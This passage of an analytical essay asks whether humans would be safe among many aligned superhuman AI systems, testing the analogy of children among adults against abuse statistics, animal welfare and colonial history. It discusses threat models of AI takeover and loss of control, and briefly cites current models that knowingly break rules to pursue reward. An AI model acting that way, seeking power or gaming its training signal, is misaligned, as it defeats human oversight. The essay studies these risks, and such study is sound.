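# Can a World with Many Aligned Superhuman AI Systems Be Safe? What the Analogy of Children among Adults Shows

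## The question and the analogy

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend. Most of the fear behind it is that a system far more capable than any human will turn out to have goals nobody wanted, take power and keep it. A different question is whether people would be safe if builders got alignment right and the world came to hold many systems this capable, built by different companies and used by different people.

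A world with many aligned AI systems is not safe by definition, because an AI can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm somebody else. Similarly, two neighbours who each hire a perfectly loyal lawyer can ruin one another, and more capable lawyers may only make this happen faster.

Every reader has lived among much more powerful people, as a young child. Adults are stronger than young children, know more, own nearly everything and can easily fool them, and the children can't control them. Most children are still safe most of the time, though far from all of them are. Writers on AI have used this comparison both to frighten and to reassure. Whether it justifies either response depends on what keeps children safe.

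### Superhuman, aligned, multipolar

A superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every task that gives power in the world, such as research, strategy and persuasion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a lower bar for the systems that worried him. They had to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give power, such as science, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. In a later series of essays, he reserved the word "superintelligent" for AI that is vastly better than any expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. Google DeepMind sets a still higher bar, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*. It compares AI with a large group of experts, and one of its four routes to that level is the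 coordination of very many AI agents.

No such system exists in late November 2026, and informed people disagree about how near one is. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports the view of Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that models now lack know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than intelligence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, finds that on real work inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Reliable alignment is also a generous assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to current systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of the reward signal that trains them.

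An aligned AI is reliably disposed to act as intended, but this leaves open whose intentions count. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An AI is value-aligned if it aims at what is good for people in general, whoever instructs it. If a landlord wants to evict a tenant, his intent-aligned AI would write the strongest eviction case it can, because intent alignment does not require it to protect the tenant. A value-aligned AI would also consider what happens to the tenant, and might decline the job.

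Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between "sovereign" AIs, whose long-term aims people would be happy to see pursued with great force, and "corrigible" AIs, which follow instructions safely even if their motives are otherwise imperfect. He thinks builders can concentrate on corrigible ones. If they do, the aligned AIs of the future will mostly be intent-aligned, and the outcome will depend on what their principals ask for. His 2021 report had already separated the problem of getting AI to behave as its designers intend from the much broader problem of "making AI go well", and noted that the designers' intentions might not be good. It also separated alignment from competence. A trading system that tries to make money for its designer and misjudges a share price is mistaken but not misaligned, because it was trying to do the right thing. So even a perfectly aligned AI can make mistakes,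 and those of a very powerful one can be large.

A world is multipolar if many AI systems, or their principals, hold power and none dominates, and unipolar if one does. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, two AI researchers, have classified the problem of handing work to AI by the number of people and AI systems involved, and Critch argues that the field should focus on the case of many people with many AIs. Carlsmith disagrees in a footnote, writing that he would feel "*substantially* better" if somebody solved the case of one person with one AI. If aligning each AI with its own user removes most of the danger, a multipolar world of aligned AI is close to safe. But most of the problem would remain unsolved if Critch is right.

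### Four things "safe" can mean

People often mean different things when they say that a world with superhuman AI would or would not be "safe", and at least four of these meanings are worth distinguishing.

Survival means that people go on living, as individuals and as a species. Welfare means that their lives go well, with health, security, company and enough to live on. Influence over the future means that what people want still affects what happens, through votes, money, work, argument or the threat of refusal. Freedom is meant here in the sense used in republican political theory, which is unrelated to the Republican Party. A person is free in this sense if nobody has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily. The opposite is domination, and a slave with a gentle master is dominated even if the master never uses his power.

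Survival, welfare, influence and freedom do not always go together. Carlsmith tells his readers that failure would leave them "killed, or forcibly disempowered", but a person could be disempowered and still live a long life. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future much like this without alarm. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias* quotes, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. People would have few skills to offer, would care mostly that the robots respected their property, and could expect a place that was "comfortable if not central". Hanson's retirees would survive and live well but have little influence, and whether they were free would depend on whether anyone could take their property away.

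Humans can also lose their influence with everyone's consent. Carlsmith defines a loss of control as an outcome in which AIs that have "gone rogue", seeking power in ways that neither user nor designer intended, become the dominant actors on the planet. These AIs could have different aims, and fight and trade with one another, while still holding all the power between them. But he does not count voluntary transfers of power to AI as losses of control. If humans handed over their companies, courts and armies one by one, each time for good reasons, they would avoid a loss of control in his sense but might have no say left in anything.

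By the same four standards, a well-loved six-year-old survives and her life goes well, but she has almost no influence on how her society is run. Other people decide where she lives, what she eats and when she goes to bed. Good laws limit what her parents may do to her, but she is still not free by the republican standard. Her lack of influence and freedom is bearable partly because childhood ends. The example of children therefore shows that the weak can survive and live well among the strong, but it shows very little about whether they can have influence or freedom.

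### The two uses of the analogy

The analogy is better known in its negative use, as an argument that humans could not control superhuman AI because children could not control adults. Carlsmith writes that superintelligent agents are to us "as adults to children, except much more so", and also compares them to aliens, demigods, and humans next to ants. In a paper on American and Chinese competition over AI, Rendall and colleagues write that supposing people could keep control over a superintelligence "determined to thwart them" is like imagining that small children could control an adult, or gorillas a human. Anthony Aguirre, whom they cite at this point, holds in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that the nature of superintelligence prevents any human institution from reliably controlling it. He does not make this conditional on its being determined to thwart people. Wang also thinks that controlling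 an AI a thousand times smarter than a human would be nearly impossible, if ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) paraphrases him correctly.

The condition that Aguirre drops matters a good deal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the reasoning of people who speak publicly about AI risk into chains of steps, and two similar chains have different premises. In the more common one, which appears fourteen times among twelve speakers, AI becomes vastly more capable and has goals at odds with human welfare. It gathers resources and protects itself, and because most possible goals have no place for humans, it displaces or destroys them. In the other, which appears six times among four speakers, AI surpasses human intelligence, and a far more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit a less intelligent one. Humans therefore cannot control AI, negotiate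 with it or contest its decisions, and the imbalance exposes them to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe.

That second chain has no premise about what the AI wants. Its conclusion depends on the word "exposes". Children too are exposed to manipulation and abuse by every adult they meet, but most adults do not take advantage of this, and some would stop another adult who tried.

The positive use of the analogy is to show that control is not necessary for safety, since children control no one and most of them live safely. Versions of this idea recur in the literature. Geoffrey Hinton hopes for AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, while Ajeya Cotra tells a much more worried story about an eight-year-old heir who must hire adults to run a company. Hanson compares humans to retirees instead. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he sees no more reason for robots to exterminate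 people than for people now to exterminate retirees, provided that the robots stay well integrated in society, gain power gradually and peacefully, and keep the peace among themselves by the same law that protects humans. Retirees do not control the young either, but they still vote and own property, which children mostly do not, so their safety is easier to explain.

The two uses are compatible, though they sound like opposite sides of a debate. To show why, let G stand for a large gap in ability between a strong and a weak party, C for the weak party's control over the strong one, and S for the weak party's safety.

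- Negative use: if G, then not C.
- Positive use: in some cases, G and not C and S.

Both can be true. To conclude from the negative use of the analogy that people are doomed, one must add the premise that anyone who lacks control is unsafe. Childhood refutes that premise, at least as a rule without exceptions. A reader can therefore accept everything Carlsmith and Rendall et al. say about control and still ask whether people would be safe.

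If people cannot control superhuman AI, their safety depends on what the AIs want, what the AIs do to one another, and whatever arrangements people made while they still could. Consider an adult who is determined to hurt a particular child. The child cannot stop him, as the negative use of the analogy predicts, but another adult might. People who use the analogy negatively usually picture one strong party facing one weak one, whereas real children live among many adults who have different interests and are somewhat willing to restrain each other. The number of AIs and whom each one serves therefore matter to the question as much as their ability does.

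### What an analogy can establish

An argument from analogy compares a source, the case people already know, with a target, the case they want to learn about. The arguer points to features the two share, observes that the source has a further feature, and infers that the target has it too. The inference is only as good as the link between the shared features and the further one. A critic can defeat it by finding a difference that bears on whatever gives the source that further feature. Adults are taller than children and software has no height, but this doesn't matter because height is not what keeps children safe. Adults were also once children, while no AI was ever a human being, and this difference could matter a lot if adults are gentle with children partly because they remember being small.

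Carlsmith examines a case of this in his 2021 report. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that people should therefore be as wary of building superhuman AI as chimpanzees should be of building humans. He calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence alone does not give one species control over another. An uneducated human alone in the wild would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many places, which suggests that much of humans' power comes from culture and technology. Most important to him, chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He leaves open whether they will control enough of them.

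The last of these differences strengthens the comparison with children, because people can try to form the character of their AI, while no child forms the character of her parents. Other differences weaken it. The gap between people and superhuman AI may grow far larger than the gap between a six-year-old and her mother. Parental attachment has also had many chances to fail and be corrected over its long evolutionary history, while the dispositions of a new AI model have had few.

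Even if the comparison survives these objections, it supports only a modest conclusion. One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that the weak are never safe without control. But to show that they are usually safe without it, we would have to know how the other cases went. Similarly, a passenger who survives a fall from an airliner proves that such falls are survivable, but not that most people would survive one.

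The analogy draws on billions of children rather than one lucky case, but they are all instances of a single kind of relation, with the same causes at work in nearly all of them. Their good record carries over to AI only if those causes do. The choice of example is also biased, because people choose childhood knowing that it tends to turn out well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers other examples with worse outcomes. It suggests that an invasive species may be a better comparison than predator and prey, which occupy different ecological niches, because developers design AI to do what people do. It also cites the mass extinction that humans are now causing unintentionally, and the record of human groups with very unequal power, which has generally been bad for the weaker group.

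These are fair examples, and a simple count of kinds of relation would probably favor that paper's view over the optimistic one. But in none of the examples did the weak party help shape what the strong one wanted. The paper's advice is to build no superintelligent agents unless someone finds a way to make them safe by design, and in a world of reliably aligned AI, someone has by assumption at least partly succeeded.

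Counting cases will not settle the question, so we have to look at causes. The most obvious is care, since parents want their children to do well for the children's own sake. Law is a separate cause, and an exchange with Hanson shows how much the two differ. In *Prefer Law to Values* he argues that what people should want from robots, as from immigrants or other people's children, is above all that they keep the law. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that shared values, in the sense of an AI that wants people to have what they want, would be worth far more. Trading with the world economy is good, but a world economy that wanted above all to please you would be far better. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, it seems at first glance that a party that didn't care about people, and was strong enough to take their property, would do so whenever the property's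 value, less the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what the owners might produce with it. Its author nevertheless came to think somewhat better of law as a protection.

Law protects children only if somebody enforces it, so they also need third-party protection, in which relatives, teachers, police and courts restrain adults who threaten them. They need peace among adults too, because wars and bitter divorces hurt children even when nobody means to. Trustees and guardians hold money and rights that children could not defend alone. Families and states need the next generation as workers, taxpayers and eventually carers, so even unsentimental adults have a reason to invest in it. Finally, children grow up. Each of these might have a counterpart among aligned AIs, though it is hard to see what the counterpart of growing up would be.

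## What protects children among adults

Almost any adult could badly injure a small child, but few do. Five mechanisms explain most of this: parental care, protection by other adults, the rough equality of adults with one another, the child's own future, and the legal duties and rights that adults hold on her behalf. These mechanisms overlap. For example, a grandmother who visits every week loves the child and also keeps an eye on the parents. But they have different causes and fail in different circumstances, so a world of AI systems might have some of them without the others.

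### How the five mechanisms work

Parents put effort and money into their children for years, and some risk their lives for them. In *The "Cinderella effect"*, the psychologists Daly and Wilson (2023) trace this to natural selection. The ancestors who were best at raising children to adulthood left the most descendants, and later parents inherited their feelings toward children. A mother with these feelings gets up at night for a crying baby even when nobody would know if she didn't.

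Care that evolved in this way is selective. Daly and Wilson expect parents to favour their own genetic offspring and young who can turn the care into better chances of surviving and reproducing, a pattern they call discriminative parental solicitude. People can also learn to care for children who are not their own. *Elevated risk of child maltreatment in families with stepparents* (2009) compared 13,538 cases of maltreatment that Dutch child protection agencies certified in 2005 with a national sample of families. Stepfamilies had a raised risk, but adoptive families had significantly less maltreatment than expected. Agencies vet people who want to adopt, so selection may explain this as much as affection does. The finding still suggests that care does not require kinship, which is relevant to AI systems because they are not related to humans.

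Third-party protection works only if somebody notices the harm, believes that it is happening, is willing to act and is strong enough to stop it. For example, a teacher sees a bruise, a social worker visits the home, and a court sends the child to live with an aunt. Such protection does not require a modern state. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, point out that where there are no police, a person suspected of killing an infant risks revenge from the infant's kin.

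Other adults also protect children without doing anything, because a would-be abuser expects them to act. Suppose an adult has no affection for a child and would gain *b* by hurting her. Let *p* be the chance that other people find out and act, and *c* the cost they would then impose on him. If he only weighs gains against costs, he will hurt her when

*b* > *p* × *c*

Care lowers *b*, on the left side. To a loving parent, hurting the child is itself a loss, so *b* is below zero and he has no reason to do it even if *p* is zero. Other adults affect the right side, and they have to keep both *p* and *c* high, because even a severe punishment does not deter a man who is sure that nobody will find out.

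The cost *c* exists only if other adults can impose it. They usually can, because adults differ much less from one another than they do from children. A strong man can overpower a child and perhaps his neighbour, but not six neighbours or a police force. Monkeys show what can happen without this balance. Daly and Perry recount the primatologist Sarah Hrdy's work on Hanuman langurs in India, which lived in troops with one breeding male and several females. When an outside male drove out the resident one, the troop's nursing infants soon disappeared, and Hrdy or a local informant saw a few of the fatal attacks. The infants had been just as weak before the takeover, but now a different male had the power and their mothers could not stop him.

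Even an indifferent adult has some reason to treat a child well, because she will grow up and he may one day need her work or care. She may also remember mistreatment and report it to the police. His own memories of childhood may make him gentler. But all of this can also lead adults to treat children worse. An adult may prefer to exploit a useful child now rather than educate her for later, and one who grew up with violence may repeat it. UNICEF's *Data Brief on Violence against Children at Home* (2025) notes that children who witness violence between partners are more likely to become victims or perpetrators as adults. In any case, people who stayed weaker than AI forever would have no future strength to offer it or use against it.

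Finally, the law gives adults duties towards children, and lets some adults exercise rights on a child's behalf. Parents must feed a child and send her to school, and a trustee must keep her money apart from his own. The American child actor Jackie Coogan found as an adult that his mother and stepfather had spent most of his earnings, and in 1939 California passed a law that let courts set part of a child actor's pay aside. Somebody still has to enforce such rights, but because people have already agreed on them, a neighbour who sees a seven-year-old working in a factory doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is wrong.

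### How much harm children still suffer

Many children are harmed despite these mechanisms. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Violence against children* (2026) estimates that up to 1 billion children aged 2 to 17 experienced physical, sexual or emotional violence or neglect in the past year. The figure includes harm by other children and strangers as well as by carers. It comes from a 2016 review, so it is at least ten years old.

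UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, gives a higher number, even though it counts only violent discipline by caregivers at home within a single month. It estimates that this affects 1.6 billion children, or two in three, with regional rates from 41% to 78%. The estimate draws on surveys from 2010 to 2024 in 102 countries with about half the world's children, and UNICEF fills the gaps with regional averages. Violent discipline here includes beating a child hard and repeatedly, but also a slap on the hand, shouting, and calling a child lazy, so the total doesn't measure how many children suffer serious injury. It does show that parental care doesn't make most homes gentle.

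Killings are much rarer. Human Wrongs Watch's *Despite being highly preventable, violence remains a horrific day-to-day reality* (2024) puts homicides of children and adolescents at around 40,000 a year. UNICEF's figures imply a world total of about 2.4 billion children, so homicide kills roughly one in 60,000 each year, and some of the killers are adolescents. Children are therefore very safe among adults in terms of survival, but they do much worse in terms of welfare.

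Much of the harm to children comes from the people who care about them most. According to the National Center for Health Research's *Child Abuse and Father Figures*, 80% of those who abused or neglected a child in the United States in 2009 were parents, and 85% of these were biological parents. This shows that love doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't show that parents are more dangerous than strangers, because parents spend far more time with children, and a stranger has no duty of care to neglect. UNICEF writes that caregivers rarely mean to cause harm. They are angry or frustrated, don't know that hitting does damage, or know few other ways to discipline a child. The inequality above doesn't describe a parent who has lost his temper, since he isn't weighing anything. Nor does it help with a parent who wants what is best for his son and hits him believing this will improve him.

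The other adult in the home is often best placed to step in, but she may need protection herself. Around 610 million children, one in four, live with a mother who suffered emotional, physical or sexual violence from a partner in the past year. In such homes one adult may well be able to overpower the other, so they lack the rough equality found among adults in a neighbourhood. UNICEF found that children in these households in Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were significantly more likely to suffer each kind of violent discipline it measured.

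### What stepfathers show about care

It is hard to measure how much care protects children, because loving parents are also subject to the law. Daly and Wilson looked for a comparison between men who face the same law but differ in affection for the child. A stepfather lives in the same kind of home as a genetic father, is about as strong, and faces the same police and courts. If he is more dangerous to the child, weaker affection may be the reason.

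Daly and Wilson found that in Canada between 1974 and 1990, genetic fathers beat to death 74 children under five who lived with them, and stepfathers beat to death 55. The genetic fathers' total covers 28.3 million child-years (one child living with such a father for one year), and the stepfathers' total covers only 0.17 million. The stepfathers' rate was therefore more than 120 times higher, at 321.6 deaths per million child-years compared with 2.6. Daly and Wilson also point out that abusive stepparents usually spare their own children, which is evidence against the explanation that stepfathers are simply more violent men. In one American study of abusive families, ten households had both stepchildren and children of the current couple, and in all ten only the stepchildren suffered abuse.

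The philosopher David Buller objected that officials may be quicker to see abuse when the suspect is a stepfather. *Reply to David Buller* (Daly and Wilson, 2023) argues that such bias could not explain the gap between stepfathers and genetic fathers. To match the stepfathers' rate, genetic fathers would have had to commit more than 500 undiscovered killings a year, but fewer than 400 Canadian children under five died each year from all causes other than disease and congenital abnormality.

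Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson raised a more damaging objection in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, which repeated Daly and Wilson's British research with police records for 2000 to 2015. The police sometimes recorded a mother's boyfriend as a stepfather even if he lived elsewhere and hardly knew the child, while population surveys counted only men who lived with the child, so comparing the two overstates the risk from stepfathers. For children under five, the risk from stepfathers was about 16 times the risk from genetic fathers in the raw records. It fell to 11 times when they counted only men who lived with the child, and to about six times when they also allowed for the father's age, because stepfathers tend to be younger and young fathers of both kinds kill more often. Among older children who lived with the man, they found no greater risk from stepfathers. Lack of kinship alone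 can't explain this difference between age groups, since a stepchild of ten is no more related to the man than a stepchild of two. The sixfold estimate is uncertain, because it is based on 66 killings, only 11 of them by stepfathers.

*Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (Temrin, 2024) examined killings of children by fathers and stepfathers from 1965 to 2009. Compared with fathers in families with two biological parents, stepfathers killed children under five at almost six times the rate, and single biological fathers at ten times the rate. Kinship did not protect the single fathers' children. Perhaps the lack of a second adult in the home matters, though single fathers and stepfathers in Sweden also had more mental health problems and more convictions for violence and drugs. The numbers are again small. Single fathers killed 13 children of all ages, and stepfathers killed 15.

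Daly and Perry still maintain that stepfathers beat small children to death at rates on the order of a hundred times higher than genetic fathers do. Nobes (2023), in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”*, accepts that young stepchildren face a higher risk, but expects other differences between the two groups of men to explain most or all of it. The estimates differ partly because Daly and Wilson's hundredfold figure covers only fatal beatings in earlier decades. For killings of every kind, newer British and Swedish estimates range from about six to sixteen times the rate for genetic fathers. Weaker affection probably explains some of the higher risk, but nobody has shown how much.

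The ratio also matters less for our question than the absolute risk. Even at Daly and Wilson's rate, stepfathers killed fewer than one in 3,000 young stepchildren a year. Yet in a survey they cite of well-established American stepfamilies, only 53% of stepfathers and 25% of stepmothers claimed any "parental feeling" for their stepchildren. So lukewarm care, together with the other mechanisms, is enough to keep nearly every child alive.

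### The same gap in ability, with very different protection

Children are much safer today than they were in ancient Rome, even though a six-year-old is still about as weak and as easy to fool compared with an adult. Something other than the gap in ability must explain the change.

Greek and Roman parents who did not want a newborn could abandon it outdoors, and law and custom largely allowed this. Some of the infants died, and strangers picked up others and often raised them as slaves. Roman law did not make killing an infant a capital crime until AD 374. These parents had the same inherited capacity for love as parents today. But parental love is selective, as Daly and Wilson argue, and parents might not extend it to a sickly baby or one child too many. Few outsiders thought the death of such a child concerned them.

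Child labour shows the difference between having a law and enforcing it. In 1819 the British Parliament banned cotton mills from employing children under nine, but it appointed no inspectors, and mill owners widely ignored the ban. The children's usefulness did not protect them, because it was the reason mills employed them. The Factory Act of 1833 kept the same age limit, extended it to most textile mills and created four inspectors with the power to enter them. Four inspectors could not watch thousands of mills, but checking was now the job of people other than the owners, who profited from the work, and the parents, who often needed the wages.

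Protection inside the home came later. In 1874 a charity worker in New York, Etta Wheeler, heard from neighbours about a girl named Mary Ellen Wilson, whose guardian beat her. Wheeler struggled to find an authority that would act, so she turned to Henry Bergh, the founder of a society against cruelty to animals. A court removed the girl from her guardian, who went to prison. The case led to the founding of the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. In Britain, an act of 1889 let the police arrest people who ill-treated a child. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children, and the UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child ten years later. Around half a billion children under five still lack adequate legal protection against physical punishment at home, according to Global Issues' *400 million under-fives regularly experience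 violent discipline at home* (2024).

Harm to children can also fall within a few decades. In England and Wales, stepfathers killed 131 children under five between 1977 and 1990, and 50 between 2000 and 2015. For genetic fathers, the number fell from 247 to 176. The later period is two years longer, so the yearly rates fell more steeply than the totals. However, Nobes and colleagues warn that the earlier count may include suspects who were never convicted. WHO reports that well-designed local programmes have cut violence against children by 20% to 50%. The measures it recommends include parent training, income support and law enforcement, none of which makes children stronger.

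Laws and inspectors don't account for all of this improvement. Wealth and contraception also helped, because parents who can feed all their children and choose how many to have are less tempted to abandon one or send her to a mill. Still, the history shows that the same gap in ability can go with very different amounts of harm. But the gap between adults and children has stayed the same, so the history can't show what would happen if the gap grew, as it may with superhuman AI.

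### When institutions close ranks

In 2012 the Australian government ordered an inquiry, the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which investigated churches, schools, children's homes and other institutions. According to its *Final information update* (2019), commissioners heard about 7,981 survivors in private sessions, learned of abuse in 3,489 institutions and referred 2,562 matters to the police. Of the survivors, 58.1% described abuse in institutions run by religious organisations, and 32.5% in institutions run by governments. Of those who said how often the abuse happened, 85.4% reported more than one episode. People chose whether to come forward, so these figures don't measure how common abuse was, but they do show that it could continue.

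Most of the adults around these children were probably not abusers. The Royal Commission's *Private sessions* describes why so few of them helped. In the old residential homes, staff often beat children openly, while sexual abuse mostly happened in private. Most children who told an adult before 1990 were disbelieved, ridiculed or punished, and many then kept silent for decades. Loving parents often trusted the church or school so much that they missed the signs, and some abusers befriended the parents before abusing the child. Institutions put their reputation ahead of the children. Adults who share an employer, a faith and a reputation to protect are likely to fail together, so twenty of them may protect a child no better than one.

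Growing up did enable the survivors to speak out, but very late. On average, they were 10.4 years old when the abuse began and 52 when they spoke to the Commission. About one in ten had never told anyone before. With a delay that long, a man who abused a ten-year-old at forty would have been over eighty by the time the survivor spoke. An abuser who expected this had little reason to fear what the child might do as an adult.

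Survivors under 25 had often been more successful at being heard. Most of them had at least one parent or carer who looked out for them, and most had told a parent first, often soon after the abuse. The parent usually then told the police, welfare agencies or the institution. Many institutions still became defensive, and some parents had to report the abuse several times. But these children had a protector who did not work for the institution or depend on it for information.

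### Which mechanisms matter most

Care has the strongest support. Adults spend many hours alone with small children, and WHO estimates reported by Human Wrongs Watch suggest that fewer than half of the children who suffer violence tell anyone and under 10% receive any help. If the chance of punishment were also one in ten, the punishment would have to be more than ten times as large as the gain to deter a calculating adult. Fear of other people therefore can't be the main reason most adults do no serious harm to children when alone with them, so most adults must not want to harm them.

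Third-party protection comes next. It explains the large fall in harm over time better than care does, since parental feeling is far older than factory inspectors and child protection agencies. Legal duties and rights seem to work mainly through third parties, since the mill owners ignored a ban when nobody inspected the mills. There is less direct evidence that rough equality among adults protects children, but without it other adults could notice abuse and be unable to stop it. The child's future seems to be the weakest protection, because it takes decades to arrive and until then can give adults a reason to put her to work.

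The mechanisms other than care fail most often where outsiders cannot see. Even fatal maltreatment, the easiest kind to detect, can go unrecognised. Daly and Wilson cite a review in Missouri of 384 deaths of children under five from external causes. Death certificates listed 58 as homicides, but the reviewers concluded that maltreatment had definitely caused 121. Even someone living in the same house may not believe a child who reports abuse. In an American study of confirmed sexual abuse, mothers believed 86% of the girls who accused their father, but only 56% of those who accused a stepfather.

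Outsiders who see only fragments also report abuse that did not happen. Canadian child welfare workers found that 43% of the reports of physical abuse in one large study were unfounded, and about nine in ten of the unfounded reports of abuse were honest errors. Anonymous callers and neighbours were wrong most often. Better protection therefore requires someone outside who can check what happened without relying on the accused adult's account. Extra watchers or greater suspicion are not enough. The parents in the Australian inquiry who trusted a school to tell them how their children were could not make such a check, and people would be in the same position if they had to rely on AI systems to tell them what those systems were doing.

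## Other relations between the strong and the weak

Children have all five protections to some degree, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. Other weak parties lack some of them. For example, people love their pets but give them few rights, and people need chickens but mostly don't care about them. In these relations, usefulness takes the place of a child's future. Usefulness here means whatever the strong party gains, now or later, by keeping the weak one alive.

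### Wild animals

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people who build machines more intelligent than themselves could keep their power and independence. He calls this the "gorilla problem" because the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans do.

Hardly anyone wants gorillas to die out. Farmers and loggers clear the forest for land and timber, and the snares that hunters set for antelope also catch gorillas. Some hunters kill gorillas for meat, but much of the damage is a by-product of other aims. The gorillas can't complain to anyone, and they have nothing to offer in exchange for the forest.

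The number of mountain gorillas rose from several hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand by 2018. Rangers guard them against poachers, vets treat the injured ones, and tourists pay large fees to see them, which gives governments and nearby villages a reason to keep the forest. The gorillas are no stronger relative to people than before. Other people protected them, partly from affection and partly for money. Most threatened species are less appealing to people than gorillas and get far less help.

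In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson attributes people's poor treatment of wild animals to the lack of a shared law. He thinks people say they care about wild animals but don't much like them, because the animals don't keep the peace and people can rarely work with them. A commenter replied that each generation of Americans since Theodore Roosevelt has given wild creatures more protection, but conceded that people also compete with them less than they used to. If the commenter is right on both points, protection may have grown partly because people had to give up less to provide it.

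Humans could at least talk to a superhuman AI. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* repeats Katja Grace's argument that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean pipes, for instance, if people could explain the job and agree on a price with them. The ability to talk does set humans apart from ants, but it helps a weak party only if that party has something the strong one wants.

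### Farm animals and bees

Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because they have something people want, but this hasn't given them good lives. Farmers slaughter most meat chickens at around six weeks, though a chicken can live for several years, and breeders have selected birds that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. The US federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover poultry. Outsiders rarely object, because most of them eat chicken and want it to stay cheap.

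Honeybees are better off than chickens. A beekeeper takes their honey, but he also treats them for parasites and feeds them when food is short. A sick colony makes little honey and pollinates few crops, while a lame chicken still produces meat. Bees can also leave, and sometimes do when their hive is unsuitable. So usefulness protects the weak best when they must be healthy to be useful, or when they can go elsewhere. Even then, the beekeeper cares about the colony rather than any single bee, and not about wild bees that pollinate nothing he sells.

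The weak can also stop being useful to the strong. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals were as strong and fast as before, but tractors and trucks did their work for less than it cost to feed them. Owners sent many to slaughter and stopped breeding replacements.

### Pets

*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) describes a 2007 conference on the future of AI where participants considered this question. Pets do much better than farm animals, though many people would find the idea of being kept as one insulting. Owners pay for their pets' food and medical care, sleep badly when their pets are ill, and grieve when they die. Most pets do no work in return.

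A pet's safety depends on somebody continuing to want it. American shelters kill several hundred thousand dogs and cats a year, many because nobody will adopt them. An owner can usually have a healthy dog put down if a vet agrees. Cruelty laws forbid torture and neglect, and neighbours can report violations, but these laws leave nearly every important decision to the owner. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used pets to argue that even well-treated people would not be free under a kindly AI.

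Affection can also do harm. People find flat-faced dogs appealing, so breeders have produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Their owners often love them. A strong party that can reshape a weak one may do so to suit its own tastes, and parents have never had nearly as much power to reshape their children.

### Conquered peoples

Unlike animals, conquered peoples could talk to the stronger party, sign treaties and hire lawyers. Their conquerors were no more intelligent than they were. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His guns and horses helped, but most of the fighters who took the city were Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs.

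In episode 48 of his podcast on AI risk, Filan (2026) interviewed Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and until 1948. Assadi adds that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to run.

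These examples are mostly about princes. The native population of central Mexico fell by well over half in the century after the conquest, mainly from disease, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people while Indian princes kept their palaces. A conquest can leave many property titles intact and still be terrible for most of the conquered people. Filan objected that conquerors have often enslaved people or taken part of what they owned. Assadi agreed that partial seizure can be economically rational, and expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions too.

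The hardest case for him is probably the Cherokee. He describes two American policies toward Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, so that the United States could acquire the rest through partly forced sales. The Cherokee did so, and by the late 1820s they also had a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. But Andrew Jackson's government did not protect them from Georgia or from the settlers moving in. In 1838 soldiers began to force them west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

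Assadi thinks taking the Cherokee's land was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. He may be right, although he says he isn't an expert on this history. But knowing that the government was acting against its own interests would not have helped the Cherokee. They had treaties, a favourable Supreme Court judgment and a way of life much like their neighbours', and they still lost their land because nobody with enough force took their side.

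British settlers took practically all of Tasmania from its Aboriginal people within about thirty years of arriving in 1803. Thousands had lived there, and the colonial government moved some 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Their descendants live in Tasmania today. Assadi considers this the clearest case of a rational total seizure, and explains it by the huge gap in technology and the lack of any shared legal system or central authority the settlers could negotiate with. Tasmania also differed from India in what the British wanted, which seems just as important. In India they lived largely on taxes and trade, which required Indians to go on working, whereas the settlers in Tasmania wanted pasture for their sheep.

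### Why a predator may take less than everything

In a story that Assadi told Filan, the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn their fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the court to let the farmers live and tax them instead, using an argument that doesn't require any sympathy for them.

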